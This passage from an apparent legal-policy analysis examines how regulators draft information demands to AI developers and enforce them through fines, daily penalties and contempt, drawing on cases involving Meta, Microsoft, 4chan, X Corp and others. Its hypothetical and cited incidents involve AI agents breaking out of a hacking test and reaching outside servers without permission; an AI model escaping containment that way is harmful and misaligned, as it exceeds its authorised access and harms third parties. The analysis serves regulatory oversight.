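The court examined each search term separately. It reviewed only the terms that Meta had challenged in time and presumed that the rest were valid. If a term had failed, the court would have struck out that term and left the others in force. A regulator should therefore write a demand as separate numbered items, so that a court can strike out one without invalidating the rest.

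This method may not survive Meta's appeal. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024) sets out Meta's objection that the lower court refused to assess whether the request as a whole was necessary. Meta has a point, since a hundred search terms that are each defensible could still add up to an unreasonable demand. But the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026) summarises the view of Rantos, the Court's adviser, that judges can't assess necessity and proportionality by quantity alone. His opinion does not bind the Court.

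Suing gained Meta less time than one might expect. In July 2020, three days before the deadline, the president of the General Court suspended the demand, but he lifted most of the suspension 14 weeks later. Meta had meanwhile handed over almost a million documents. The case was still under way when the Commission fined the company €797.7 million in 2024 over its classified advertising service, as CNA's *Setback for Meta as court adviser backs EU regulators in data spat* reports.

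American judges treat burden similarly. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court said that some burden is to be expected and that a firm must show complying would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal business. An AI developer's objection is more likely to succeed if it can say which systems it would have to stop and for how long. The regulator can respond by accepting a sample first, or by having its own technical staff search the logs where they are stored.

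### Privilege, trade secrets and personal data

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that the tax authority could not obtain the answers that managers had given to their company's lawyers about payments abroad, but could question the managers itself. Similarly, if a developer put its lawyers in charge of investigating an AI incident, their report might be privileged, but the logs they studied would not be.

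EU competition law protects less legal advice from disclosure than US law does. In *AM&S Europe* (1982), the Court of Justice limited privilege in the Commission's competition investigations to messages with independent lawyers, and in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) the court refused to extend privilege to in-house lawyers. If judges apply this rule to the AI Act, an American developer might have to give EU regulators a legal memo that it could lawfully withhold from US regulators.

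A firm can check for privileged material before it hands anything over, and the General Court counted this among the safeguards in Meta's case. The firm may label too much as privileged, so regulators usually require a list of every withheld document, with its date, author, recipients and general subject. The regulator can then challenge a suspicious entry, such as a "legal" memo that no lawyer wrote or received.

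Trade secrets seldom justify a refusal, because the FTC is not allowed to publish them and the AI Act requires the European Commission to protect them. A developer can reasonably worry about leaks, since someone who stole its model weights could run the model. The regulator can reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive files on the developer's premises or through a secure connection.

Personal data caused more trouble in Meta's case. According to CNA, the company said the demand would cover children's school reports and autopsy reports on family members. The eventual solution was a virtual data room, an online space with restricted access, where Meta would put documents that contained sensitive personal data and had nothing to do with its business. A few officials could look at them with an equal number of Meta's lawyers present, and would hear the lawyers' comments before adding anything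 to the file. If the two sides still disagreed about a document, Meta could ask a director at the Commission to decide.

Business documents that also contained personal data did not get this treatment, and Meta has appealed on that point too. Data protection law did not excuse Meta from answering, because it lets firms process personal data when they are legally obliged to, and the Commission's decision created that obligation. An Article 91 request is also binding, so the same argument should apply to it. AI logs may contain a lot of personal data, including users' conversations and anything that agents copied from other people's computers. A regulator that doesn't need to identify the people in the logs can let the developer replace their names with codes.

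### Retaliation for protected speech

An American agency's demand can pass the ordinary tests and still be unlawful if the agency sent it to punish someone for speaking. In May 2025 the FTC sent a civil investigative demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog that had criticised Elon Musk and his platform X. According to the order of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, the FTC demanded all of the group's analyses of social media advertising, the data and code behind them, and its regular financial statements and budgets, among much else.

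Media Matters sued before the FTC had asked any court to enforce the demand. In August 2025 a district judge blocked the demand, finding that the FTC had probably acted with "retaliatory animus" (MediaPost, *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says*). The FTC's chairman and others had made public statements about the investigation that ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* describes as openly partisan. The appeals court voted two to one against lifting the block, and the dissenting judge called the evidence of retaliation "sparse" (Today's General Counsel, *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*).

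The appeals court never gave a final ruling. On 4 May 2026, Media Matters (2026) announced a settlement in which the FTC withdrew the demand and promised not to send a similar one. This account comes from the winning side, which called the result a "complete and total victory".

A few days earlier, the Supreme Court had made it easier for some recipients to sue early. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, for the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of donors. The state wanted to ask a sample of the donors whether they had been misled into thinking the centres provided abortions (Religion Clause, *Supreme Court*, 2026). The case was called *First Choice v. Platkin* until the attorney general changed, and is now *First Choice v. Davenport*.

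On 29 April 2026 the Court ruled unanimously that First Choice could challenge the subpoena in federal court. *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Court found the subpoena did harm as soon as the state issued it, before any court had enforced it, because it discouraged people from associating with the group. The Court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the subpoena was lawful.

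AI developers will probably try to use both cases. They publish research and criticise bills, which might well annoy a regulator. But First Choice won because the state wanted to know who its donors were, and the logs of a hacking test would reveal nothing comparable. A developer claiming retaliation would also need evidence of the regulator's motive. Even a weak claim can delay the regulator, since a judge may block the demand while the case continues.

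The regulator's best protection is to write down its reasons before it sends the demand, and to send similar demands to other firms that had similar incidents. It should leave out items about the developer's lobbying or contacts with journalists unless they are part of the suspected breach. Its officials should not announce that they intend to punish the developer.

### Foreign laws that forbid disclosure

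A firm may object that handing over the records would be a crime in another country. American courts usually give this some weight but don't treat it as a complete excuse. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company was suing to recover property that the United States had seized during the Second World War. A judge ordered the company to produce a Swiss bank's records, although Swiss secrecy law forbade disclosing them, and dismissed the case when it did not fully comply. The Supreme Court held that the order was proper but the dismissal was not, because the company had tried in good faith to comply and had obtained some 190,000 documents.

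*Aérospatiale* (1987) arose from a plane crash in Iowa. The French manufacturers argued that French law barred them from giving evidence except through a treaty procedure. The Supreme Court held that American judges could order the evidence anyway, after weighing how important it was, how specific the request was, where the information came from, whether there was another way to get it, and both countries' interests. This was a private lawsuit, but courts have used similar factors for government demands. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld contempt orders against three Chinese banks that had withheld records because of Chinese law.

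This problem is likely to arise with AI developers. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval, and several Chinese developers have received requests from the European Commission. The regulator should first ask for copies kept outside China. For the remaining records, it can require the firm to identify the law and the documents it covers. It can also require proof that the firm has applied for permission, since a firm that never applied will have trouble claiming good faith.

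### Rewriting the vague demand

Suppose the example developer has reported that in June its agents broke out of an internal hacking test, codenamed Harbour, and reached another company's servers. The developer also sells an advanced model in the EU. Instead of "all safety information", the Commission could write:

1. Legal basis and purpose: This request is under Article 91 of the AI Act. We are checking whether you met your duties to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents, in connection with the Harbour test.
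2. Logs: Send the full logs of every model in the test from 1 to 20 June, including the models' reasoning, the commands they ran and the test network's traffic records.
3. Evaluation reports: Send every draft and final report from 1 March to 31 July on these models' hacking skills, or on the safeguards meant to contain them.
4. Internal messages: Send all messages from 1 June to 31 July to or from the head of security, the test's lead engineer and the three staff on call that contain "Harbour" or the other company's name.
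5. Format: Keep the logs in their original searchable form with their timestamps, and keep messages in their threads with attachments.
6. Missing or withheld records: List each one, with the reason.
7. Deadlines: Send an inventory of the logs and their deletion dates within five working days, the logs within fifteen, and everything else within thirty.
8. Responsible person: Name an officer with authority to represent the company, who will sign a description of the search and confirm that the answer is complete.
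9. Preservation: Stop any automatic deletion of these records today.
10. Sanctions: You may be fined up to 3% of your worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if you do not answer or if your answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

The developer can no longer claim that it doesn't know what to send. Objecting that the items are irrelevant would also be weak, since every item concerns the test or the models in it. The developer could still object to the burden, but it would have to say which item was too much and send the others in the meantime. The early inventory would show within a week whether it was cooperating.

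Privilege and trade secrets could still justify withholding a few passages, but item 6 would make the developer identify them. Personal data would need safeguards if the agents had copied customer files. The new wording would do little about a foreign secrecy law, although specificity counts in a request's favor under the *Aérospatiale* factors. Careful wording also can't fix a bad motive, but a claim of retaliation has little support when the demand follows a reported incident and ignores the developer's public statements. Item 9 is weaker than it looks, because the rules on models give the Commission no express power to order preservation.

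A precise demand can also miss things the regulator doesn't know about. In the Hugging Face case, a request limited to July would not have covered the warning signs OpenAI's staff noticed in late May. The Commission could also ask the developer to list every occasion since January when agents in a test reached the internet without permission, and to say who knew about each one. The answer would give the Commission the dates and names for its next demand.

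## Fines imposed by the regulator

Suppose the example developer has sent nothing by the deadline in the Harbour demand. Many regulators can then fine it without first going to court. They may be able to impose a one-off fine for missing the deadline, a periodic penalty payment for each further day it fails to respond, or both.

A one-off fine can still be useful after a firm has answered, because it gives the firm a reason to meet the next deadline. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined the pornography company Youngtek £100,000 for answering an information request late. If a firm still hasn't answered, the regulator needs a penalty that grows with each day of delay.

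### How the EU sets a daily penalty

The European Commission's competition investigators have been able to impose both fines and daily penalties for decades, and the AI Act's rules on AI systems are similar. Article 23 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main competition procedure law, allows a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover for supplying incorrect or misleading information, or for answering a binding decision late, incompletely or not at all. Article 24 allows a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

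The Commission imposes a daily penalty in two decisions. In the first, it orders the firm to answer by a certain date and sets the sum the firm will owe for each day it is late. If the firm misses the date, the penalty starts to build up, but the firm doesn't have to pay yet. The Commission must then hear the firm before adopting a second decision, which fixes the total. If the firm has complied by then, the Commission may set a lower total than the daily sum would produce.

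This discount gives a late firm a reason to comply before the second decision. It also lets the firm hope to pay less per day than the Commission threatened.

In March 2017 the Commission threatened the chipmaker Qualcomm with penalties of €580,000 a day. Qualcomm had revenue of about $23.6 billion in its 2016 financial year, so this was roughly 1% of its daily turnover, a fifth of the maximum. A judge refused to suspend the demand that July, and Qualcomm later lost its challenge to the Commission's questions. No second decision fixing a total is publicly known, so the threat probably worked without Qualcomm having to pay anything. The €8 million a day that the Commission threatened against Meta in 2020 was much closer to the maximum, given Meta's revenue of about $71 billion the year before.

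Microsoft is the best-known firm to have received the second decision. In 2004 the Commission ordered it to give competitors the technical information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. In November 2005 the Commission threatened to fine Microsoft up to €2 million a day because the documentation was still inadequate. In July 2006 it fixed the total at €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days, and raised the threat to €3 million a day. The dispute over what Microsoft charged for the information lasted until October 2007 and cost the company another €899 million, which the General Court later reduced to €860 million.

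Microsoft owed this information to its competitors, so the case differs slightly from a refusal to answer a regulator, but the Commission used the same power. Microsoft held out for months against a penalty of less than 2% of its daily turnover, so a daily penalty can be too small to make a firm comply quickly even if the total becomes very large.

The AI Office's power to impose daily payments over AI systems is newer and has no track record. *Article 75c Non-compliance, Fines and Periodic Penalty Payments* doesn't describe a second decision fixing the total, or a discount for firms that comply late. It gives the office five years from the end of a continuing breach to impose a sanction, and five more to enforce it once the decision is final. A developer therefore can't escape a penalty just by waiting a few months after answering.

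### Fixed fines for incomplete and misleading answers

The Commission has used fixed fines mostly against firms that answered badly. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook profiles. The Commission found that matching had been technically possible in 2014, and that Facebook staff had known. In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, less than half the maximum of 1% of turnover, and left its approval of the merger in force. Facebook had agreed to pay about $19 billion for WhatsApp, so even the maximum fine would have added little to the price.

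The Commission fined General Electric €52 million in a similar case in 2019. While the Commission was reviewing General Electric's purchase of a wind turbine blade maker, the company said it was not developing any offshore turbine more powerful than its existing one. The Commission learned from another company that General Electric was already offering customers a turbine twice as powerful. In both this case and METR's check of the transcripts against the message board, a matching record held by someone else revealed the gap.

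Both fines came under the EU's merger rules. Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission fined Eurofield, a maker of artificial turf, and its former parent company about €172,000 in September 2025 for an incomplete answer in a competition investigation. These were small firms, so the sum is a poor guide to what a large AI developer would pay. But the fine suggests that the Commission is now willing to punish an incomplete answer as an offence in itself.

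Australia's dispute with X Corp shows how long a fixed fine can take. In February 2023 the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, sent Twitter 31 questions about how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. Twitter merged into X Corp three weeks later. The company replied on the deadline, 29 March, but left five questions or sub-questions blank and answered many others only in part. It filled the gaps on 5 May, after the regulator listed them in a letter.

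X Corp had by then been in breach for 37 days. In October 2023 the regulator issued an infringement notice, which offered to settle the matter for A$610,500. X Corp didn't pay, arguing that it had never had to answer a notice addressed to Twitter, a company that no longer existed. It lost in court in October 2024 and July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Federal Court of Australia ended the dispute on 21 May 2026 in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), with an agreed penalty of A$650,000 plus A$100,000 towards the regulator's costs. Resisting cost X Corp A$139,500 more than the original offer, besides its own lawyers' fees, and delayed the payment by more than two years.

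The judge noted that the maximum was only A$687,500. He thought a penalty close to it would be a real deterrent and "not simply a cost of doing business". That is hard to believe, because ACS, the Australian Computer Society, cites a Bloomberg estimate that X had revenue of A$3.63 billion in 2024, which equals the penalty about every 94 minutes. The judge couldn't go above the maximum, so the legislature would have to raise it for the penalty to matter to a company of this size.

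### What the AI Act's maximum fines come to

The AI Act avoids Australia's problem by tying its maximum fines to turnover. For the example developer, which has an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fines are as follows.

| Failure | Maximum under the AI Act | Example developer |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding or misleading about a model | 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €600 million |
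| Disobeying a decision about an AI system | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | €600 million |
| Misleading the AI Office about an AI system | 1% or €7.5 million, whichever is higher | €200 million |
| Each further day of disobeying a decision about an AI system | 5% of average daily turnover | €2.74 million a day |

At these maximums, the daily penalty takes 219 days to add up to the €600 million fine. The period is the same for any firm with an annual turnover above €500 million, because the fine is 3% of annual turnover and the daily penalty is 5% of average daily turnover, so both rise in proportion to turnover.

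For firms with annual turnover below €500 million, 3% of turnover is less than €15 million, so the maximum fine is the Act's fixed amount of €15 million. A firm with a turnover of €100 million could face a fine of €15 million but a daily penalty of only about €13,700, which would take three years to add up to the same amount. The one-off fine is therefore a much more serious threat to a small developer.

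The AI Office can impose both a fine and daily payments for an AI system. If the example developer ignored a decision about its chatbot for a year, it could owe €600 million for the refusal and €1 billion in daily payments. For a model, the Commission probably can't impose daily payments, so the most the developer could owe is €600 million.

Actual fines will usually be lower than these maximums, and developers can't easily predict them. The Act gives less detailed criteria for fining model providers than for fining firms over AI systems, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #11* by the law firm Freshfields. There are also no past fines under Article 101 to use as a guide.

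### When withholding pays

A firm that cares only about money will keep withholding as long as another day of secrecy gains it more than it expects that day to cost. This can be written as

g > p × (d + f)

where

- g is what the firm gains from one more day of secrecy
- p is the probability that it will really have to pay
- d is the daily penalty
- f is the amount by which one more day raises the one-off fine

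Suppose the example developer makes a profit of €1 million a day from a product that it would have to withdraw if the regulator saw its safety records. If the AI Office imposed the maximum daily penalty of €2.74 million, and nothing else changed, the developer would do better to hand over the records if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than about 36%. If it thought the chance was only 25%, the expected penalty would be about €0.7 million a day, less than its profit, and it would withhold the records.

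Now suppose the records concern a model, so there is no daily penalty and d is zero. Each further day of withholding still has a cost at first, because a longer delay can raise the fine. If the developer expects the fine to grow evenly to €600 million over two years, it grows by about €820,000 a day. With a 90% chance of having to pay, as the developer sees it, the expected cost is about €740,000 a day. That is less than the €1 million a day the developer gains, so it keeps withholding the records.

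The Commission's position weakens once the fine reaches its maximum, or once the developer is certain what it will be. Another day of silence then adds nothing to the fine, so f is also zero. This makes the whole right-hand side of the inequality zero, and the developer will continue if it gains anything at all from secrecy. Paying the fine doesn't change this, because the developer has lost that money whatever it does next. After 600 days, the product's profits would have covered even the maximum fine.

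The inequality leaves a lot out. Customers may leave a company that openly defies its regulator, and a leak may make the secret worthless. Braithwaite's interviews also suggested that many managers want to obey the law. But a firm may gain far more than €1 million a day from secrecy in the few weeks before a stock market listing, and much less afterwards. The regulator will rarely know g, because the evidence is in the records the firm is withholding, but it can estimate a plausible upper limit from the revenue of the product concerned.

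A regulator without a daily penalty can restore some of the pressure by repeating its demand. Each new demand has its own deadline, and the regulator can fine the developer again for missing it. A fine of €300 million every six months would average about €1.6 million a day. With a 90% chance of paying, the developer's expected cost would be nearly €1.5 million a day, which exceeds the €1 million gain.

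The Commission couldn't realistically issue a fine each month, because it has to hear the provider before each one. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence. The European Commission's text of Article 101 doesn't settle whether a second refusal to send the same logs would be a new infringement with its own maximum fine or part of the first one. It would be safer for the Commission to ask for something new each time. In the Harbour case, it could demand the logs of later tests of the same models, or an explanation of what the developer has done with the original logs since the last deadline.

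### Collecting from a firm abroad

The probability that a firm pays, p, depends heavily on where it keeps its assets. The American message board 4chan has tested this more openly than any other company.

In April 2025 Ofcom ordered 4chan to send its written assessment of the risks from illegal content on the site. Ofcom made a second demand for 4chan's worldwide revenue, which it needs to calculate the maximum fine for a large firm. 4chan provided neither. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records that on 13 October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for both failures, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public in March 2026, confirms that the daily penalty ran for all 60 days and totalled £6,000.

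4chan's fine under that decision stopped growing in mid-December 2025, even if the company still didn't respond, because of the 60-day limit, which Ofcom had called proportionate to the breach. The total of £26,000 was far below the £18 million that British law allows even for small firms, and about a quarter of what Youngtek owed for answering late.

In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000, mostly for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography. According to City AM's *Here’s a picture of a hamster*, 4chan had not paid the earlier fines, and its lawyer, Preston Byrne, answered the new one with a computer-generated picture of a giant hamster. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reported that he sent another hamster picture when Ofcom renewed its demand for the money in July. 4chan does not appear to have paid anything since.

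If 4chan had property in Britain, Ofcom could ask a British court to confirm the debt and then have bailiffs seize and sell the property, but 4chan says it has no presence, infrastructure or operations outside the United States. For such companies, Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) explains that collecting a fine may depend on whether a foreign court will recognise a British judgment. Ofcom also can't ask a court to block a site just because its owner hasn't paid a fine.

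4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington to stop it from enforcing its demands. On 15 September 2026 a judge dismissed the case because American law makes foreign government bodies largely immune from such suits, as Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) explains. But he said Ofcom would most likely have to enforce any British judgment in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*. He added that the forums could defend themselves there.

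In further remarks quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), the judge said that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and that they don't have to enforce foreign penalties even when the Constitution is not at issue. Byrne, who is 4chan's lawyer, says this effectively ends the case, but the judge made the remarks in passing, without deciding whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights. Still, the rule against enforcing another country's penalties is two centuries old in American law, and Ofcom would need a strong argument to overcome it.

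LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines* reports that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, accepted before a parliamentary committee on 20 October 2026 that Ofcom may never recover some fines. Of the nine unpaid fines, one was under appeal and another was not yet due. She argued that the fines had still worked, because most of the companies had changed their conduct. Nine days later, in LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines*, she said that nine of the eleven companies had either introduced the protections Ofcom wanted or left the British market.

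That is a reasonable defence when the aim is to protect British children, but it is weaker when the aim is to obtain information. A pornography site that blocks British visitors protects them but gives Ofcom no information. In December 2026 Ofcom fined Web Prime, which runs a pornography site, £30,000 for ignoring an information demand. Web Prime had already blocked British users, but it still faced a penalty of £200 a day until it answered or until 26 January 2027, according to Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*. An AI developer could also leave a market and take its records with it.

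Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition software, has avoided paying much larger fines. It built its database by copying billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The French authority had also ordered Clearview to stop collecting photographs of people in France and delete those it had, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it was late. When Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, the authority set the amount due at €5.2 million in 2023, much as the Commission does in its second decision.

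Together these fines come to €95.7 million. When the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria in October 2025, it said that EU authorities had found no way to enforce the fines. Clearview had no office in the EU and said it had no customers there, so the authorities had no local property to seize and could not threaten its sales. It also denied that EU data protection law applied to it. In Britain, where the regulator had fined it £7.5 million, Clearview did appeal. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal overturned that ruling in 2025 and sent the case back.

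Fines are much easier to collect from the largest AI developers than from 4chan or Clearview, because these developers have offices and paying customers in Europe, and national authorities in every EU country must enforce a fine that the Commission imposes. For the example developer, p would probably be close to one if it sold its products widely in the EU. It could be close to zero for a foreign laboratory that published its model for anyone to download and had no European office, staff or bank account.

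### Whether American agencies can fine without a jury

In the United States, a regulator faces a constitutional obstacle before it can try to collect a fine. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in "suits at common law", roughly the types of case that courts historically decided with a jury, usually over money. For decades many federal agencies nevertheless imposed penalties after hearings before their own officials.

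The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, fined the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy $300,000 for securities fraud without a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that he was entitled to one, mainly because fines are meant to punish, and courts of law had traditionally imposed such penalties. The Court also considered how closely securities fraud is related to fraud under the old common law.

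The Court recognises an exception for "public rights" in fields such as immigration, tax collection and public benefits, but it refused to extend the exception to the SEC's case. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could call into question more than 200 statutes that allow agencies to impose penalties.

Mobile phone companies soon tested how far the ruling went. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, fined four of them for failing to protect customers' location data. The fines were about $80 million for T-Mobile, $57 million for AT&T, $47 million for Verizon and $12 million for Sprint. The companies paid, then argued in the appeal courts that the FCC had denied them a jury. AT&T won and the other three lost.

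The Supreme Court settled the conflict on 4 June 2026 in *FCC v. AT&T*, ruling for the FCC by eight votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the decision depended on what happens if a company doesn't pay. The FCC can't collect the money itself, so the Department of Justice has to sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury, which gives no weight to the FCC's findings. Until then, the company owes no interest or penalty for not paying, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid order against it in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could have taken the money from Jarkesy's wages or tax refunds.

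The companies objected that they could either pay at once and get an appeal without a jury, or defy their main regulator and wait for a trial that might never come. The Court answered that a nonbinding order could not take away their right to a jury. Justice Thomas agreed with that reasoning but dissented because the companies had paid believing they had to, and he wanted them to get their money back.

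*FCC v. AT&T* upheld this type of penalty by establishing that a company can ignore it for years without legal consequence. The Congressional Research Service says more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a trial. At least eleven other federal statutes work in a similar way, so the problem extends beyond telecommunications. If Congress gave an AI regulator the same power, a developer that had ignored an information demand could ignore the fine as well. In the inequality, p would depend on whether the Department of Justice chose to sue, which the agency seeking the records would not control.

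Congress could try to add a daily penalty that grew until the firm answered, but it is unclear whether courts would uphold it. The Court relied partly on the fact that waiting for a trial cost the companies nothing extra, and a growing penalty would make waiting expensive. The government could reply that the penalty was for the firm's continued silence, which the firm could end at any time, and not for insisting on a jury. It could also argue that refusing to answer an agency, unlike fraud, has no close equivalent in the old common law. However, *Jarkesy* gave most weight to the type of sanction, so this second argument might not be enough.

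This dispute mostly doesn't affect the existing American powers over AI developers. The government already has to sue to recover the FTC's small daily charge, and the attorneys general of California and New York also have to sue for penalties, in state courts where the Seventh Amendment doesn't apply. An American regulator that needs a developer's logs within weeks therefore has little to gain from a fine, and would do better to ask a judge to order the developer to hand them over.

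## Court orders and contempt

Most American agencies can't penalise a firm just for ignoring an information demand. They have to ask a court to order the firm to comply, and the firm faces a serious penalty only if it disobeys that order. This is contempt of court, which is civil if the sanction is meant to make the firm comply and criminal if it is meant to punish.

Contempt proceedings are slower than a fine from the regulator, but the sanctions can be much heavier. A judge can usually set a daily penalty without any statutory maximum, and the firm can't wait years for a jury trial before paying, as it could with a regulator's fine after *FCC v. AT&T*.

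### From the demand to the penalty

If the FTC sent the example developer a civil investigative demand for the Harbour logs and got no answer, it would have to go through these steps:

1. The FTC petitions a federal court. It attaches the demand and a sworn statement of what it is investigating and what the developer has failed to send.
2. The judge tells the developer to explain why it shouldn't have to comply. The developer can argue that the demand is irrelevant or too burdensome, or that it covers privileged documents.
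3. If the judge rejects these objections, the court orders the developer to hand over the logs by a set date. The developer can appeal, but must obey in the meantime unless a court suspends the order.
4. If the developer misses the date, the FTC returns to court and proves that the order was clear and that the developer disobeyed it.
5. The judge finds the developer in contempt and threatens a specific penalty, which the developer can still avoid by complying.
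6. If the developer still doesn't comply, the penalty takes effect. A daily fine grows until the developer hands over the logs.

*In re Sealed Case* (Pan, 2023), a D.C. Circuit opinion, requires contempt to be proved by "clear and convincing evidence". This standard is stricter than "more likely than not" but less strict than the one for a criminal conviction. An agency can easily meet it if the firm has sent nothing, but if the firm has sent some records, the agency needs evidence that others exist.

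Getting the first court order can take months. In September 2023, Elon Musk failed to appear for testimony that the SEC had subpoenaed about his purchases of Twitter shares. The SEC went to court that October, and in February 2024 a judge ordered him to testify. He missed another date that September and finally testified in October. The court refused to sanction him for the missed September date because he had since testified and agreed to pay the SEC's travel costs. A firm can exploit this by spending a year on objections and complying just before a judge finds it in contempt, so that it pays only its lawyers.

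Twitter's dispute with the government moved much faster, because it began with a search warrant, which is already a court order. In January 2023 prosecutors investigating interference with the transfer of power after the 2020 election obtained a warrant for data from Donald Trump's Twitter account. A separate order forbade Twitter to tell anyone about the warrant. Twitter received both on 19 January and had to produce the data by 27 January. It did not dispute the warrant, but it missed the deadline and said on 1 February that it would not comply until the court had ruled on the secrecy order.

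On 7 February the judge found Twitter in contempt but gave it until 5 p.m. that day to comply, which Twitter's lawyer said she believed it could do. If it missed the deadline, it would be fined $50,000 for the first day, and the daily fine would double each day after that. Twitter sent some of the data on time and the last of it at 8:06 p.m. on 9 February, 51 hours late. The judge counted calendar days, so Twitter owed fines for three days of $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000, a total of $350,000.

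### Defences to contempt

A court won't use a daily fine to make a firm do something impossible, but the firm has to support its claim that it can't comply. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court required a company president to produce evidence that he didn't have the records the tax authority wanted. He also couldn't use the contempt hearing to challenge the original order.

In a private lawsuit, the Mexican state oil company Pemex said that a 1982 fire had destroyed many of the documents that the other side, Crawford, had subpoenaed. According to the legal website Justia, the judge suspected that Pemex was disobeying on purpose but did not yet hold it in contempt. The judge gave Crawford one day to list exactly which documents it needed, and gave Pemex about two weeks to produce them. A list like this helps even if the fire was real, because the firm then has to say which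 of the documents burned.

AI developers can make more technical claims about why they cannot comply. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face attack. If a developer said this in response to a court order for access, the judge would want to know who held the keys and how much time and money it would take to restore the model, because expense alone does not make restoring it impossible.

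A firm can also argue that the order was ambiguous. This is a good defence if the firm couldn't tell what it had to produce, but it should have asked before the deadline. Twitter waited until after its deadline to raise several questions about the warrant, including which dates one item covered and whether it had to produce "fleets", a type of temporary post it had discontinued. The judge took the late questions as evidence that Twitter had not seriously tried to comply.

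Finally, the firm may argue that it substantially complied. Pan left open whether the D.C. Circuit accepts this defence. If it does, the firm must have taken all reasonable steps within its power, and good faith alone isn't enough. Twitter argued that it could not have worked any faster after the hearing on 7 February. The court instead considered Twitter's conduct since it received the warrant on 19 January, which was a much weaker record of compliance.

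In a private lawsuit in the 1990s, a judge gave the public relations firm Kamber ten days to obey a subpoena. The judge later sanctioned Kamber for producing documents from its off-site storage long after the deadline, according to Justia. Kamber had not asked for clarification or more time. An AI developer with an enormous archive of logs should therefore tell the judge early how long a search will take. The regulator should keep a record of every offer it makes to answer questions, because the firm may later claim that nobody would explain the order.

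### How judges set the amount

The main rules on contempt come from a court case over a 1946 coal strike. The federal government was running the mines, and a judge had ordered the miners' union not to end its contract while the court considered whether it could. The union went on strike anyway, and the judge fined it $3.5 million.

In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge who sets a fine to secure compliance must consider:

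- the harm that continued disobedience threatens to cause
- how likely the sanction is to work
- the defendant's financial resources, and so how heavy a burden the fine would be

The Court found the fine excessive. It made the union pay $700,000 as punishment, and another $2.8 million only if the union did not comply within five days of the Court's formal order. To comply, the union had to withdraw its notice ending the contract and tell its members it had done so. Justices Black and Douglas would have made the whole fine conditional, partly because the union seemed to sincerely believe it was acting legally.

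A conditional lump sum puts all the pressure on one deadline. If the union had let the five days pass, it would have owed the $2.8 million whatever it did next, and the judge would have had to threaten a new penalty to make it comply. A daily fine keeps up the pressure, although each day adds less than the lump sum would.

Regulators can't easily assess the harm a firm does by withholding documents they haven't seen. This problem came up in 1973, during the government's competition case against IBM. IBM had given many documents to a rival, Control Data, in another lawsuit. It said that about 1,200 of them were confidential communications with its lawyers, which it had let Control Data have by mistake. The judge in the government's case ruled that IBM had given up its right to keep them confidential. When IBM still refused to give them to the government, he fined it $150,000 a day.

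IBM objected that the judge had not considered the harm its refusal was causing. Oakes (1973) rejected this argument for the majority of a federal appeals court in *International Business Machines Corporation v. United States*. Requiring the judge to measure the harm from withholding unknown documents would be "to expect miracles of the court", and a reasonable fine based on the facts he had was enough. IBM had also blocked the government's attempt to present evidence of harm. Judge Timbers dissented, pointing out that the Supreme Court had said judges "must" consider the harm, and that the judge who set the fine had no evidence except IBM's balance sheet.

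The wording of *United Mine Workers* supports Timbers's reading, but that reading would reward a firm for keeping the regulator ignorant. A regulator investigating an AI incident can largely avoid this dispute because, even if it doesn't know what the logs contain, it can show how many outside computers the agents reached and whether the developer is still running the same models. The judge can use that evidence to estimate the risk of further delay.

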